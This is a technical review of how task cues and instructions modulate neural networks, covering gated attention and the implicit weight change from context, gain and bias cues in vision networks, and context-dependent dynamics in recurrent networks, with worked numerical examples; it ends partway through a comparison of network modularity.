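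The extra term is equivalent to a gate on the head's output. It acts like a prefix whose value is zero, so the prefix formula reduces to

new output = (1 − a) × old output

If s(0) = log E is the score of the extra term, then

1 − a = Z / (Z + E) = 1 / (1 + E/Z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log Z − s(0))))

The last expression is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, applied to log Z − s(0). The head's output is therefore its ordinary output multiplied by this factor. With Z = 3E the factor is 0.75, and (2, 0) becomes (1.5, 0). If a change of task lowers every content score by 3, Z is divided by about 20 and the factor drops to 0.13. The head is then nearly off, although the ratios between the content tokens' weights are unchanged.

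Some models do something similar without a special term. They put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens of the text even when those tokens are irrelevant, a pattern researchers call an *attention sink*. The sink is exactly equivalent to a gate only if its value vector is zero. Otherwise it also adds a bias, as any prefix does.

The proof also helps explain why adding a sink term that changed with the length of the text barely reduced dilution when Gollapudi and colleagues tried it. A sink multiplies the weights of relevant and irrelevant documents by the same factor, so it can't raise the relevant document's share of the output. Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents did help, because it widens the gaps between scores and so changes the ratios between the weights.

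Other recent designs include an explicit gate. One form of it is

gated output = sigmoid(Gx) × ordinary output

where x is the current token's stream, G is a matrix of trained weights, and the multiplication is entry by entry. A sink gives each head a single factor that depends on how well the content matches the query. An explicit gate can give every entry its own factor, and it computes these from the stream, where an earlier head may have left a task vector.

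*A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Qiu and colleagues put gates at five places in the attention layer. Gates on the head's output before the final linear transformation, and gates on the value vectors, gave the largest improvements. Qiu and colleagues credit the added nonlinearity and the gates' blocking of many entries, which also reduced attention sinks. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified statistical model, recovering the parameters of ordinary attention to a given accuracy takes exponentially many data points, whereas with a gate the number grows only as a power of the required precision. They also show that one can estimate the function that ordinary attention computes quite efficiently, so we can infer little from the result about how well an ungated model predicts.

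This work shows that recent attention layers contain multiplicative gates like those that designers of earlier networks had to connect to a task cue by hand. None of it tested whether the gates in attention layers respond to tasks in particular.

### The claim that context changes the weights

Some researchers describe the effect of a prompt as a temporary change to the model's weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact version of this idea for an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer.

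Let m0 be the vector that the feedforward layer receives for some token when the context is absent, and m1 the vector it receives when the context is present. With W as the layer's first weight matrix, the context changes the units' totals from W·m0 to W·m1. One could get the same totals without the context by finding a change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)m0 = W·m1

Dherin and colleagues prove that the smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

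ΔW = W(m1 − m0)m0ᵀ / |m0|²

Multiplying ΔW by m0 gives W(m1 − m0), the required difference, because m0ᵀm0 = |m0|². ΔW has *rank one*, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. It responds to only one direction in its input and can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the output.

For example, suppose the feedforward layer directly receives the output of the head from the start of this section, so that m0 = (2, 0) and m1 = (1.5, 1). Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Then ΔW has the rows (−0.25, 0) and (0.5, 0), and W + ΔW has the rows (0.75, 0) and (0.5, 1). Multiplying W + ΔW by m0 gives (1.5, 1), which is m1, as expected.

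*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended the result to any token, any layer, and the combination of residual stream and normalisation that transformers commonly use. The weight change still has rank one. But the residual stream also carries the effect of the context past the feedforward layer, so the equivalent change also includes a vector added to the layer's final bias. Innocenti and Achour tested the equations on a five-layer transformer that had learned to fit linear functions from examples in its input, and found a close match.

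This theorem restates the computation for a single query and does not show that a model learns from its prompt. Calculating ΔW requires m1, which can only be obtained by running the attention layer with the context present. A different query generally needs a different ΔW. Suppose another query gives the output (0, 2) without the prefix, and again has a = 0.25. With the prefix, the correct output is 0.75 × (0, 2) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (0, 2.5). The matrix calculated for the first query instead gives (0, 2), the same output as without the prefix.

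The formula also works for any m1 and any nonzero m0, including those from an untrained network with random weights and a meaningless prompt. Dherin and colleagues write that the model never computes the weight change, and that a single fixed change can't, in general, represent a context exactly. As the prompt grows token by token, the weight changes form a sequence, which they show can be rewritten as steps of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. But they acknowledge that any sequence of additions to a matrix can take that form.

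Experiments can test whether one stored change could approximately replace a context. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single ΔW to as many as 100 queries with the same context, using a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The more queries they used, the better the fixed change worked on new ones. This suggests that the context had a similar effect on many queries in that model, but it doesn't show that an instruction has a similar effect across queries in a language model.

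Attention without a softmax comes closer to producing stored weights. In such a *linear attention* head, token j's weight is q·k(j), and the context contributes Mq to the output, where M is the sum of v(j)k(j)ᵀ over the context tokens. M is the same for every later query, so the context has effectively generated a weight matrix, as a hypernetwork does. The softmax prevents this because its denominator changes with the query.

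### A fixed cue and a written instruction

In the image networks of Perez and colleagues, the designers chose which layers received the task signal, and a given feature then got the same scale and shift at every location. A written instruction has no fixed entry point. Each token's query determines how much it takes from the instruction, so a can be 0.5 for one token and 0.01 for the next. It can also differ between heads, and between layers, since the instruction's tokens change as they pass through the model, whereas an ordinary task cue is the same vector for as long as the task lasts.

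A recurrent network that reads an instruction as text has to carry it forward in its internal state, along with everything else it has read, whereas a transformer can return to the instruction's tokens at every later position. Dherin and colleagues compared the two designs by replacing the attention layer with a recurrent one of similar size. As they added examples to the prompt, the implicit weight change settled in the attention model but kept fluctuating in the recurrent one. However, they tested the models on learning linear functions from examples, not on following written instructions.

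An instruction can change the content tokens' activations only if it comes before them. Its own tokens then have the same activations whatever content follows, so they act as a prefix, as in the derivation. If the instruction comes last, all the task-specific processing has to happen at its own tokens and those that follow. The queries at these tokens can vary with the instruction, but the content's keys and values stay the same.

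An instruction placed after the content also differs from a cue vector in that its task signal depends on the input. Its tokens have already incorporated information from the content when later tokens attend to them.

The order of the query and documents is therefore a practical choice. Gollapudi and colleagues put the documents first and the query last, so that the model could process the documents once and reuse the stored keys and values for every query. They note that earlier systems also put the query before the documents, which improved performance, but those systems must reprocess the whole collection for each new query.

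## Experiments on feedforward and vision networks given a task cue

When researchers use a task cue instead of a written instruction, they can choose which layer receives the task signal and whether the signal is added to that layer's activations, multiplied by them, or both. They can then train otherwise identical networks with different routes for the signal, or switch off one route in a trained network and measure how much performance drops.

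### Hundreds of detection tasks

Thorat and colleagues used this design to compare gains with biases. The networks had to report whether an image showed the cued object. The researchers made the objects from ten handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels of all ten in the same way. Each scrambling gave ten new objects, so 10, 25 or 50 scramblings gave 100, 250 or 500 objects, and each object had its own detection task.

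The image fed a hidden layer of 32, 64 or 128 rectifier units, which fed a yes-or-no output. Each layer computed

h(n) = ReLU(W(n)(g(n−1) × h(n−1)) + b(n))

Here h(n) is the vector of activations in layer n, and h(1) is the image. The gains g scale a layer's output, and the biases b shift the summed inputs in the layer that receives it.

When Thorat and colleagues switched off the gains in networks trained with both gains and biases, accuracy fell by an average of 43.0 percentage points, almost to the 50% expected from guessing. Switching off the biases lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points. Biases still worked well in networks trained without gains. In new networks with 32 hidden units and 250 tasks, accuracy was 94.7% with both signals, 94.8% with gains only, and 90.9% with biases only.

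The two results are compatible if gains and biases can have the same effect. Suppose a hidden unit's total input is always between 0 and 2, and the network needs the unit in task A but not in task B. Either a gain of 0 or a bias of −2 would silence it in task B. A network trained with both might learn the gain and leave the bias at 0. Removing the gain would then ruin task B and removing the bias would change nothing, even though a network with only biases would have learned the −2. Removing a signal after training therefore shows whether that network relies on it, but finding out what the signal could have done requires retraining.

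Thorat and colleagues suggest that gains come to dominate during joint training because they multiply the activations and therefore get larger gradients, the slopes that determine how training changes each parameter. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the researchers trained with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so larger gradients don't automatically lead to larger changes.

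### Questions about pictures

Perez and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger question-answering network. They made each scale or shift independent of the question by replacing it with its average over the training set, instead of switching a signal off.

| | Thorat and colleagues | Perez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with both | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Trained with gains only | 94.8% | 96.9% |
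| Trained with biases only | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| Gains disabled after joint training | −43.0 points | −65.4 points |
| Biases disabled after joint training | −3.9 points | −1.0 point |

The drop of 65.4 points probably overstates how much of the task information was in the scales. In the trained network, the scales ranged from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at 0, and 36% were negative. Averaging them would switch on features that the question had switched off and reverse the sign of others, giving later layers combinations of activations that never occurred in training. That disruption may explain some of the lost accuracy, but the remaining accuracy of about 32% is not far above the 21% of a network that Perez and colleagues trained without access to the question, so the shifts alone can't have carried much task information.

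They also tested which properties of the scales mattered. Restricting the scales to values between 0 and 1, as in a conventional gate, lowered accuracy to 95.9%, the same accuracy as when the scales did not depend on the question. Allowing only positive values, or only values between −1 and 1, gave 96.3%. This suggests that the network benefits from amplifying and reversing features as well as suppressing them. But the differences are small, and accuracy varied by 0.4 points between repeated runs of the best design.

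New scales and shifts can also adapt a fixed image network to unfamiliar questions. Perez and colleagues took freely written questions about the same kind of picture and retrained only the part of the model that turns a question into scales and shifts, which raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.9%. They also built new scales and shifts by adding and subtracting existing ones. For "How many cyan cubes are there?", they added those for cyan spheres and brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. In a network trained without cyan cubes, this method raised accuracy from 71.5% to 80.7% on the questions to which it applied, about a third of the test.

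### Where the cue enters

In the digit networks, the cue could act on the step from the image to the hidden layer, on the step from the hidden layer to the output, or on both. If it acts only on the later step, the hidden units compute the same features for all tasks, and the cue can only select among them. With 32 hidden units and 500 tasks, accuracy was 87% when the cue acted only on the later step and 94% when it acted on both.

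The benefit of early modulation grew as the hidden layer got smaller and the number of tasks increased, as one would expect if a small layer cannot represent every task's features. Adding more noise to the images, which makes each task harder, also increased the benefit.

But the tasks differed less than they seem to. Thorat and colleagues chose the images without the cued object at random, so with 50 scramblings only about one in 50 of these images had the same scrambling as the cued object. A network could therefore do well by recognising the scrambling and ignoring the digit. They confirmed this on a network with 500 tasks, which scored 94.3% at rejecting the cued digit under a different scrambling but only 60.9% at rejecting a different digit under the cued scrambling.

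Early gains are particularly well suited to detecting a scrambling because they act on individual pixels. Thorat and colleagues suggest that each scrambling may spread the digits' pixels in a characteristic way, so the gains could act as a mask that fits only that scrambling. This may also be why modulating only the early step worked as well as modulating both. The advantage of early modulation could be much smaller with natural photographs.

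An earlier experiment found a different effect of network size. Thorat, van Gerven and Peelen (2018), in *The functional role of cue-driven feature-based feedback in object recognition*, trained a network to recognise items of clothing, froze it, and only then trained a cue to adjust the gains and biases of its hidden units. The cue helped less when the hidden layer was smaller, probably because a cue can only rescale the features that a frozen network already has, and a small network has few. The digit networks learned their features and the cue's effects together.

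The cue's benefit depended more on what the frozen network had learned than on its size. The test images showed up to four items, and the score was the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. For a network with 3,072 hidden units trained only on single, sharp items, the cue raised the score by 11.7 points when the number of items varied, compared with 1.5 points for one trained on the full range of images.

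### Scaling the features of a trained network

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, also kept a trained network's weights fixed, but they calculated the cue's effect instead of training it. They used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and replaced its last layer with yes-or-no classifiers for 20 categories. The classifiers, which were trained on ordinary photographs, were 64.4% accurate on pairs of overlaid photographs and 55.6% accurate on grids of four.

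To help the network find a category, Lindsay and Miller scaled each feature map according to how strongly it usually responds to that category:

new activation = (1 + strength × tuning) × old activation

The tuning value is the difference between the map's average response to the category and its average response to all categories, divided by the standard deviation. With a strength of 0.75, a tuning value of 0.4 makes a map 30% more active, and a value of −0.4 makes it 30% less active.

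Applying this to the last convolutional layer improved accuracy by 18.8 points on the overlaid photographs and by 22.8 points on the grids. Earlier layers gave smaller improvements, and scaling all layers at once did no better than scaling one. These results are best cases, since Lindsay and Miller chose the most successful strength for each category and layer. When they increased the strength too far, the classifiers began to produce false positives.

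They also compared multiplying activations with adding a multiple of the tuning value to each unit's total before the rectifier. Multiplying generally worked best, provided it also weakened the maps that respond little to the category. This may be because an added constant can activate a unit even where its feature is absent from the image, whereas multiplying leaves an activation of 0 unchanged.

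A task signal can still be useful in the earlier layers, where scaling maps by their tuning gave weak results. When Lindsay and Miller instead calculated how each map would have to change to improve the classifiers' answers, and scaled the maps accordingly, the middle layers gave clearly larger improvements than they had under scaling by tuning. The last layers gave about the same. A map's tuning was a poor guide to its effect on the answer, and the correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to 0.5 in the late ones. In some cases, increasing the activity of a map that strongly prefers a category made the network less likely to choose that category. When the scaling happens early, such errors have more layers to spread through. Thorat, van Gerven and Peelen likewise found that scaling by tuning improved their clothing network's score by at most 3 points, far less than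 trained modulation did.

Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *The perceptual boost of visual attention is task-dependent in naturalistic settings*, froze VGG-16 and trained only a set of nonnegative gains that multiplied the output of its convolutional layers. They trained a separate set for each of 85 subsets of the network's categories. In every case, accuracy rose on the chosen categories and fell on the others. The improvement was larger for small subsets and for difficult categories, and smaller when the categories resembled each other. This last result makes sense, because rescaling features can't do much to separate categories that produce nearly the same features.

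### A gate that training builds from an added cue

Most of these networks had gains from the start. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) gave their network only a task cue appended to its input, which acts as a bias, in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*. The network, which had one hidden layer of rectifier units, received an image of a blurred blob and had to judge its horizontal position in task A and its vertical position in task B.

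Flesch and colleagues varied the size of the networks' random initial weights. With large initial weights, training mostly changed the output weights and left the hidden layer close to its random starting point, which is called *lazy learning*. With small initial weights, the hidden units developed new features, which is called *rich learning*. Both kinds of network learned the tasks, but the lazy ones learned them up to ten times faster.

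In the hidden layers of the lazy networks, the representations of the blobs formed a grid in both tasks, with distances that reflected both horizontal and vertical position. In the hidden layers of the rich networks, the representations of blobs that differed only in the irrelevant position moved close together. The representations were spread out mainly along a direction for horizontal position in task A and mainly along a direction for vertical position in task B. These two directions were at right angles, and a third direction distinguished the tasks.

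The task cue produces this pattern by adding a bias to each hidden unit's input before the rectifier, as in the two-unit worked example. In the rich networks, the weights from the two cue entries became negatively correlated, especially for units that were active in only one task. The cue raised such a unit's total input in one task and pushed it below zero in the other. Up to about 60% of the hidden units were active in only one task, and their input weights favored the position that mattered in that task. Because the two tasks used different units, the hidden layer represented their relevant positions along perpendicular directions.

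Ablation confirmed that the rich networks relied on this gate. Setting the task-specific units to 0 reduced accuracy to about 70%, and removing the units for one task lowered accuracy only on that task. The remaining units responded in both tasks and supported one compromise rule, which gives the right answer when the two tasks agree. Removing only these units did not affect accuracy.

In the lazy networks, the distances between blobs in the hidden layer mostly followed the input, but the cue must still have interacted with the image there. If changing the cue had only shifted every hidden representation by the same amount, the output weights would have ranked the blobs in the same order in both tasks. Measures of representational geometry can therefore be misleading, because the distances can be nearly the same in both tasks even when the network relies on the part that differs to solve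 them.

Rich learning also made the networks more robust to noise in the images. They needed only three dimensions of hidden activity to keep their full accuracy, whereas the lazy networks needed eight. However, as Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022) explain in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, high-dimensional representations let a simple readout draw many different distinctions, which makes a new rule quick to learn. Flesch and colleagues also got the rich pattern from large initial weights by penalizing large weights during training, so the initial weights alone don't determine which pattern a network learns.

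### Gates that protect an earlier task

These networks were trained on both tasks in random order. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) trained a similar network on one task first and then on the other. It forgot the first task and applied the second rule to every input. The cue weights did not become negatively correlated, because the cue never changed during training on each task, so the network could learn the task without using it.

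Setting the cue weights by hand solved the problem. Each hidden unit got a positive bias in one task and a negative bias in the other, and training adjusted the rest of the network. During the second task, the rectifier kept the first task's units at 0, so training did not change their weights.

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues then tried to get the network to learn these biases. After every ordinary training step, they applied a *Hebbian* update, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Their version makes a unit's weights converge on the direction in which its inputs vary most. In their data, this direction was the difference between the two cues, so each affected unit ended up with cue weights of opposite sign. The network then learned the second task without forgetting the first. This required a careful balance between the two kinds of update, and some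 forgetting returned with longer blocks.

They also blurred the cue by mixing in cues from earlier trials. With tasks in random order, this often mixed the two cues together. As the blurring increased, fewer units specialised in one task, and the network drifted toward a single compromise rule for both. (Flesch and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment that people, too, did worse after practising two such tasks in mixed order than after practising them in blocks.)

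A multiplicative gate also prevented forgetting in *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues, 2022), where a network learned to compare faces by popularity and by competence, one comparison at a time. One cue left half of the 128 hidden units unchanged and set the other half to 0, and the other cue did the reverse. The hidden layer's activity before the gate contained a two-dimensional map of the faces, which the gate then compressed.

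*Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization* (Masse, Grant and Freedman, 2018) had already used gating for this purpose, combined with a method that protects weights important for earlier tasks. Fixed gates can't reflect what related tasks have in common. Thorat and colleagues' digit network reached 71.1% accuracy on 500 tasks with random gains and biases, compared with 94.0% with trained ones.

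### The limits of a built-in route

A network that has gains and uses them shows that gains are useful when available, but not that a network without them would develop anything similar. The same caution applies to comparisons with the brain. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a network whose units change their responses with attention much as neurons do, but gating was built into the network.

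The work by Flesch and colleagues on blobs is better evidence on this point because the network learned its gate in training, from an additive cue and a rectifier, rather than having one built in. Even so, the cue was a separate input with a fixed code for each of two tasks, and it was correct on every trial. The network also had only one hidden layer where it could use the cue. A language model gets the task from ordinary words and can also redirect its attention. It might still use gates of the same kind, but it has many other ways to use the instruction.

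The tests are also harder to apply to language models. Perez and colleagues could replace the scales with their averages because the scales were a separate list of numbers. In a language model, researchers first have to find which activations carry information about the task, and those activations may also carry information about the content.

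## Experiments on recurrent networks trained on many tasks

In a recurrent network, a task signal can change how activity develops over a whole trial, which is useful when the network has to accumulate noisy evidence. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two monkeys on such a task. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots, and a cue told them to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour.

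One hypothesis was that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the region that makes the decision. Mante and colleagues found no evidence for this in their recordings from the prefrontal cortex, where both motion and colour influenced activity whichever was relevant. They then trained a recurrent network on the same task, with the cue as an extra input. After training, the network's output followed the running total of the relevant signal, and the irrelevant signal did not affect it.

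### How an added cue selects an input

Units in networks of this kind typically follow an equation such as

rate of change of x = −x + J tanh(x) + Bu + Dc

Here x contains the units' totals, J the recurrent weights, u the stimulus and c the cue. Tanh turns the totals into activations between −1 and 1. The leak term −x makes each total decay if nothing sustains it.

The cue stays the same throughout a trial, so Dc is a constant input. It determines the network's *operating point*, the totals at which activity settles when there is no stimulus. The operating point matters because tanh is steep near 0 and flat far from it. A small change in a unit's total changes its activation by the same amount if the total is 0, but by only about a hundredth as much if the total is 3. An added cue can therefore act as a graded gate, controlling how strongly each unit responds to changes in its other inputs.

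Three units are enough to show how this solves the dots task:

rate of change of x1 = −x1 + motion + b1(task)

rate of change of x2 = −x2 + colour + b2(task)

rate of change of z = tanh(x1) + tanh(x2) − 0.995

The third unit's connection to itself cancels its leak. Let b1 and b2 be 0 and 3 in the motion task, and 3 and 0 in the colour task. Without a stimulus, x1 and x2 settle at these values. Since tanh(0) + tanh(3) = 0.995, z then stays at its current value. The network has a line of operating points, one for each value of z, and this *line attractor* lets it store a running total.

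Suppose a brief pulse of motion raises x1 by 0.1, and x1 then decays back to its resting value. In the motion task, z rises by 0.1 and stays at its new value. In the colour task, z rises by only 0.001. The pulse disturbs x1 equally in both tasks, but it leaves a lasting trace only in the motion task. A researcher recording x1 would correctly conclude that nothing had filtered out the irrelevant motion signal.

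The trained network had many more units, but Mante and colleagues describe its mechanism in a similar way, using an approximate line attractor and a *selection vector*. Each unit has an entry in the selection vector, which gives how far a small displacement of that unit eventually moves the network along the line. In the example, the vector is (1, 0.01, 1) in the motion task and (0.01, 1, 1) in the colour task. A pulse's lasting effect is the dot product of the selection vector and the displacement the pulse causes.

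### Changed inputs or changed dynamics

A task can change this dot product in two ways. It can change the input vector, meaning the displacement that a pulse causes, or it can change the selection vector, which depends on the network's internal dynamics. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, separate the two contributions exactly. If s1 and i1 are the selection and input vectors when a feature is relevant, and s2 and i2 are those when it is irrelevant, then

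s1·i1 − s2·i2 = s̄·(i1 − i2) + (s1 − s2)·ī

where s̄ and ī are averages over the two tasks. The first term on the right is the contribution of changed inputs, and the second is the contribution of changed dynamics. Pagan and colleagues point out that even a large change in the inputs has no effect on the decision unless it has a component along s̄.

How much each term contributes depends on whether one measures totals or activations. In the three-unit network, a motion pulse changes the total x1 by 0.1 in both tasks, so the difference between the tasks lies entirely in the selection vector when one measures totals. The same pulse changes the activation tanh(x1) by 0.1 in the motion task but by 0.001 in the colour task, and z adds up these changes in the same way in both tasks. The difference therefore lies entirely in the input when one measures activations.

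This affected the original conclusion about the trained network. Pagan and colleagues explain that the 2013 analysis used the totals, so it could not have found a change in the inputs for this type of network. When they trained 1,000 new networks and repeated the analysis with the activations, most still relied mainly on a changed selection vector. Turning down the units that receive the irrelevant stimulus would count as a changed input in this analysis, so the cue must mostly have acted through the later interactions between units.

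However, training finds only some of the possible solutions. Pagan and colleagues also built networks with any mixture of the two mechanisms, and all of them produced average activity that resembled the monkeys'. Similar average activity is therefore weak evidence that a trained network and the monkeys' brains share a mechanism.

Pagan and colleagues looked for better evidence in rats, which heard a 1.3-second train of randomly timed tones and had to judge either which side most of them came from or whether most were high or low. The researchers distinguished fast selection from slow selection. If the task changes how far a pulse immediately moves activity along the line, selection is fast. Selection is slow if the task changes the selection vector, or changes the input only in directions away from the line, because the difference between tasks then takes time to reach the line. (The three-unit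 network is slow in this sense, since the pulse has to pass from x1 to z.)

If selection is slow, a tone just before the decision leaves too little time for it, so that tone's influence on the choice should depend less on the task than an earlier tone's influence. In seven rats, the speed of selection in brain activity predicted this pattern in their choices, with a correlation of 0.73 in the expected direction. Rats that performed the task well differed widely in selection speed, and a single rat could be fast for one feature and slow for the other.

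These data can't distinguish between the two slow mechanisms. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) had a similar problem when they fitted models to monkey recordings in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. A model in which the task changed the recurrent dynamics did as well as one in which it subtly changed the inputs.

### Gain control in low-rank networks

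Networks with very simple recurrent connections make it easier to see how a cue controls a large population. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose connections are the sum of a random part and a part of low rank. If the low-rank part has rank one, the connection from unit j to unit i is m(i)n(j)/N, where N is the number of units. Leaving out the random part, unit i settles at

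x(i) = κ·m(i) + I(i)

κ = average over all units j of n(j)·tanh(x(j))

where I(i) is the external input, including the cue. All the feedback in the network passes through the single number κ.

If a weak stimulus of strength u enters unit j with weight a(j), its direct effect on κ is

u × average of n(j)·slope(j)·a(j)

where slope(j) is the slope of tanh at unit j's operating point. Suppose half of the units have n(j)·a(j) = 1 for motion and 0 for colour, and the other half have the reverse. With all slopes at 1, both features have an effect of 0.5u. In the motion task, let the cue push the colour units to totals of 3 or −3, balanced so that their constant activations cancel out in κ. Their slopes fall to 0.01, and the effect of colour falls to 0.005u. Motion keeps its effect of 0.5u. The cue has changed the gain of one group of units by *saturating* them, which means pushing them to where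 tanh is flat.

The groups are essential because if the cue saturated a random half of all units, it would reduce both effects to about 0.25u, and the network would be no better at distinguishing the relevant stimulus from the irrelevant one. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* reports that training can produce the necessary structure. In that experiment, the stimulus and readout weights were random and fixed, and training adjusted only the recurrent and context-input weights. The trained network selected the relevant stimulus by gating groups of units.

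Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic show that rank-two connections are enough for the task of Mante and colleagues. Rank one can also be enough, but according to Pagan and colleagues, rank-one networks can solve the task only by changing their inputs. The equation for κ suggests that this is because the recurrent connections always apply the same weights, n, to the activations, so the task can change the activations but not how the network combines them.

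### Twenty tasks in one network

With only two tasks, it is hard to tell whether a network reuses parts of one solution for another. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained each network on 20 tasks, using a one-hot input to indicate the current task. Some tasks required a response toward a stimulus or in the opposite direction. Others involved comparing two stimuli, remembering one over a delay, or ignoring input from one of two senses.

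The researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied across the trials of each task. The units formed clusters whose activity varied mainly in a particular set of tasks, and lesioning a cluster (silencing all its units) mainly impaired performance on that set. Related tasks shared clusters, so the networks did not have a separate subnetwork for every task.

Yang and colleagues also combined cues. Given the cue for an immediate opposite response, plus the cue for a delayed response, minus the cue for an immediate response, a network could respond in the opposite direction after a delay. Each cue adds its own vector to the units' summed inputs, so adding and subtracting cues amounts to adding and subtracting biases. Perez and colleagues similarly composed the scales and shifts for "cyan cubes" from those for other objects.

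Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that such networks reuse patterns of dynamics, which they call *dynamical motifs*. For example, tasks that required memory for a direction used the same ring of stable states, where each direction corresponds to a point on the ring. Other motifs included boundaries between two decisions and rotations of the activity. In networks whose activations could not be negative, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and lesioning a cluster impaired the tasks that depended on its motif.

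The three-unit network shows how a cue could switch a network between motifs without changing its weights. The cue moves the network to an operating point with different slopes, and therefore different effective connections between units. Two tasks can share a motif if their cues lead the network to similar operating points during the phase of the trial that requires it.

### Instructions in sentences

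A one-hot cue gives a network no information about how to do an unfamiliar task, because the weights from the new task's entry in the cue are untrained and the vector they add is arbitrary. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, replaced such cues with written instructions. A pretrained language model turned each instruction into a vector called a *sentence embedding*, which a recurrent network received along with the stimuli.

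In one experiment, recurrent networks were trained on most of a set of 50 tasks and tested on the rest. Given only an instruction, the best networks averaged 83% correct on tasks they had never practised. Their representations of related tasks were arranged similarly to the embeddings of the instructions.

Sentence embeddings make this possible because they overlap. The network still receives Vc, as with any appended cue, where c is the embedding and V holds the weights on its entries. But every instruction now uses all the columns of V, so training on "respond in the opposite direction" also changes the vector added for other instructions that mention the opposite direction. The unfamiliar tasks combined practised skills in new ways, so the result doesn't show that an instruction can produce a computation whose components the network lacks.

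### Adding to units or scaling connections

In all these networks, the cue enters by addition and its multiplicative effects arise from the nonlinear function. Vedovati and Ching (2024), in *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics*, compared this design with one that scales the recurrent connections directly. With a one-hot cue, the scaled connection from unit j to unit i is

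J(i, j) × (1 + α·h(i)·h(j))

where h contains one trained number per unit for the current task and α sets the overall strength. If α·h(i)·h(j) is −1, the connection disappears for that task. An added cue also has one trained number per unit and task, so the two designs have equally many task-specific parameters.

The networks had to remember a point on a circle during a delay and then give a response that depended on the task. Vedovati and Ching varied the number of tasks and units and recorded the error after 1,000 rounds of training. Networks with an added cue needed up to six times as many units as those with scaled connections for the same number of tasks. Because this comparison uses the error after a fixed amount of training, longer training might narrow the gap.

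Combining both designs had little further effect on the number of units required, but made the networks much more robust to ambiguous cues. Vedovati and Ching trained all the networks with noise in the cue and tested them with increasing amounts. The responses of networks with only one kind of cue became more variable, while those of the combined networks hardly changed. (The combined networks had both sets of task-specific parameters and could also train the strength of each, so some of their advantage may come from this extra flexibility.)

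The two designs also led to different geometries. During the delay, each task's memories formed a ring. An added cue shifted the rings for different tasks relative to one another, and scaled connections rotated them. This is partly because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so without an added term, −x is a resting state whenever x is. Scaling the connections can therefore reshape or rotate the set of resting states but can't move it away from the origin. A pure shift and a pure rotation both preserve the distances within a ring, so comparing only the distances within each task can't distinguish them.

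When the networks learned a fifth task by training only its cue parameters, those with added cues improved faster at first, but those with scaled connections performed slightly better in the end. The combined networks learned the task faster than an ordinary network that could change all its weights.

Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, take the multiplicative approach further. Their recurrent weights are a sum of low-rank components. A separate system infers the current phase of the task, such as seeing a stimulus or making a response, and sets how strongly each component contributes. Since different tasks share phases, they can share components. The design thus builds in the reuse that Driscoll and colleagues found in trained networks. Shan and colleagues report that it reduced forgetting when the network learned six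 tasks in sequence.

### Modules that single units do not reveal

The clusters that Yang and colleagues found appear in networks whose activation function is softplus, a smooth version of the rectifier. They are much weaker in tanh networks, where most units contribute to many unrelated tasks. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) distinguishes modularity, the grouping of units by what they respond to, from geometry, which stays the same under any rotation of the activation space. A network could therefore represent two tasks in separate directions even if every unit takes part in both.

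Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this idea by ablation in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They looked for two subspaces (sets of directions in activation space), each containing enough information for one task. They searched at three levels. At the first, each subspace had to consist of whole units. At the second, they could rotate the activation space before dividing it. At the third, they could also stretch and skew it, within limits.

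They then set one subspace to zero at every time step and measured the loss of accuracy on both tasks. Their index is the smaller of the two intended losses (on the task matching the removed subspace) minus the larger of the two unintended losses (on the other task), or 0 if this is negative. Suppose removing subspace A lowers accuracy by 50 points on task A and 5 on task B, and removing subspace B lowers it by 40 points on task B and 10 on task A. The index is then 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

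Saha and colleagues applied this method to networks of 256 units trained on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks, and to tanh networks trained on the task of Mante and colleagues. In the 256-unit networks, they compared the task of responding in the opposite direction with the task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Level of search | 11 tasks, softplus | 11 tasks, tanh | Motion or colour, tanh |
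|---|---|---|---|
| Whole units | 0.59 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 | near 0 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

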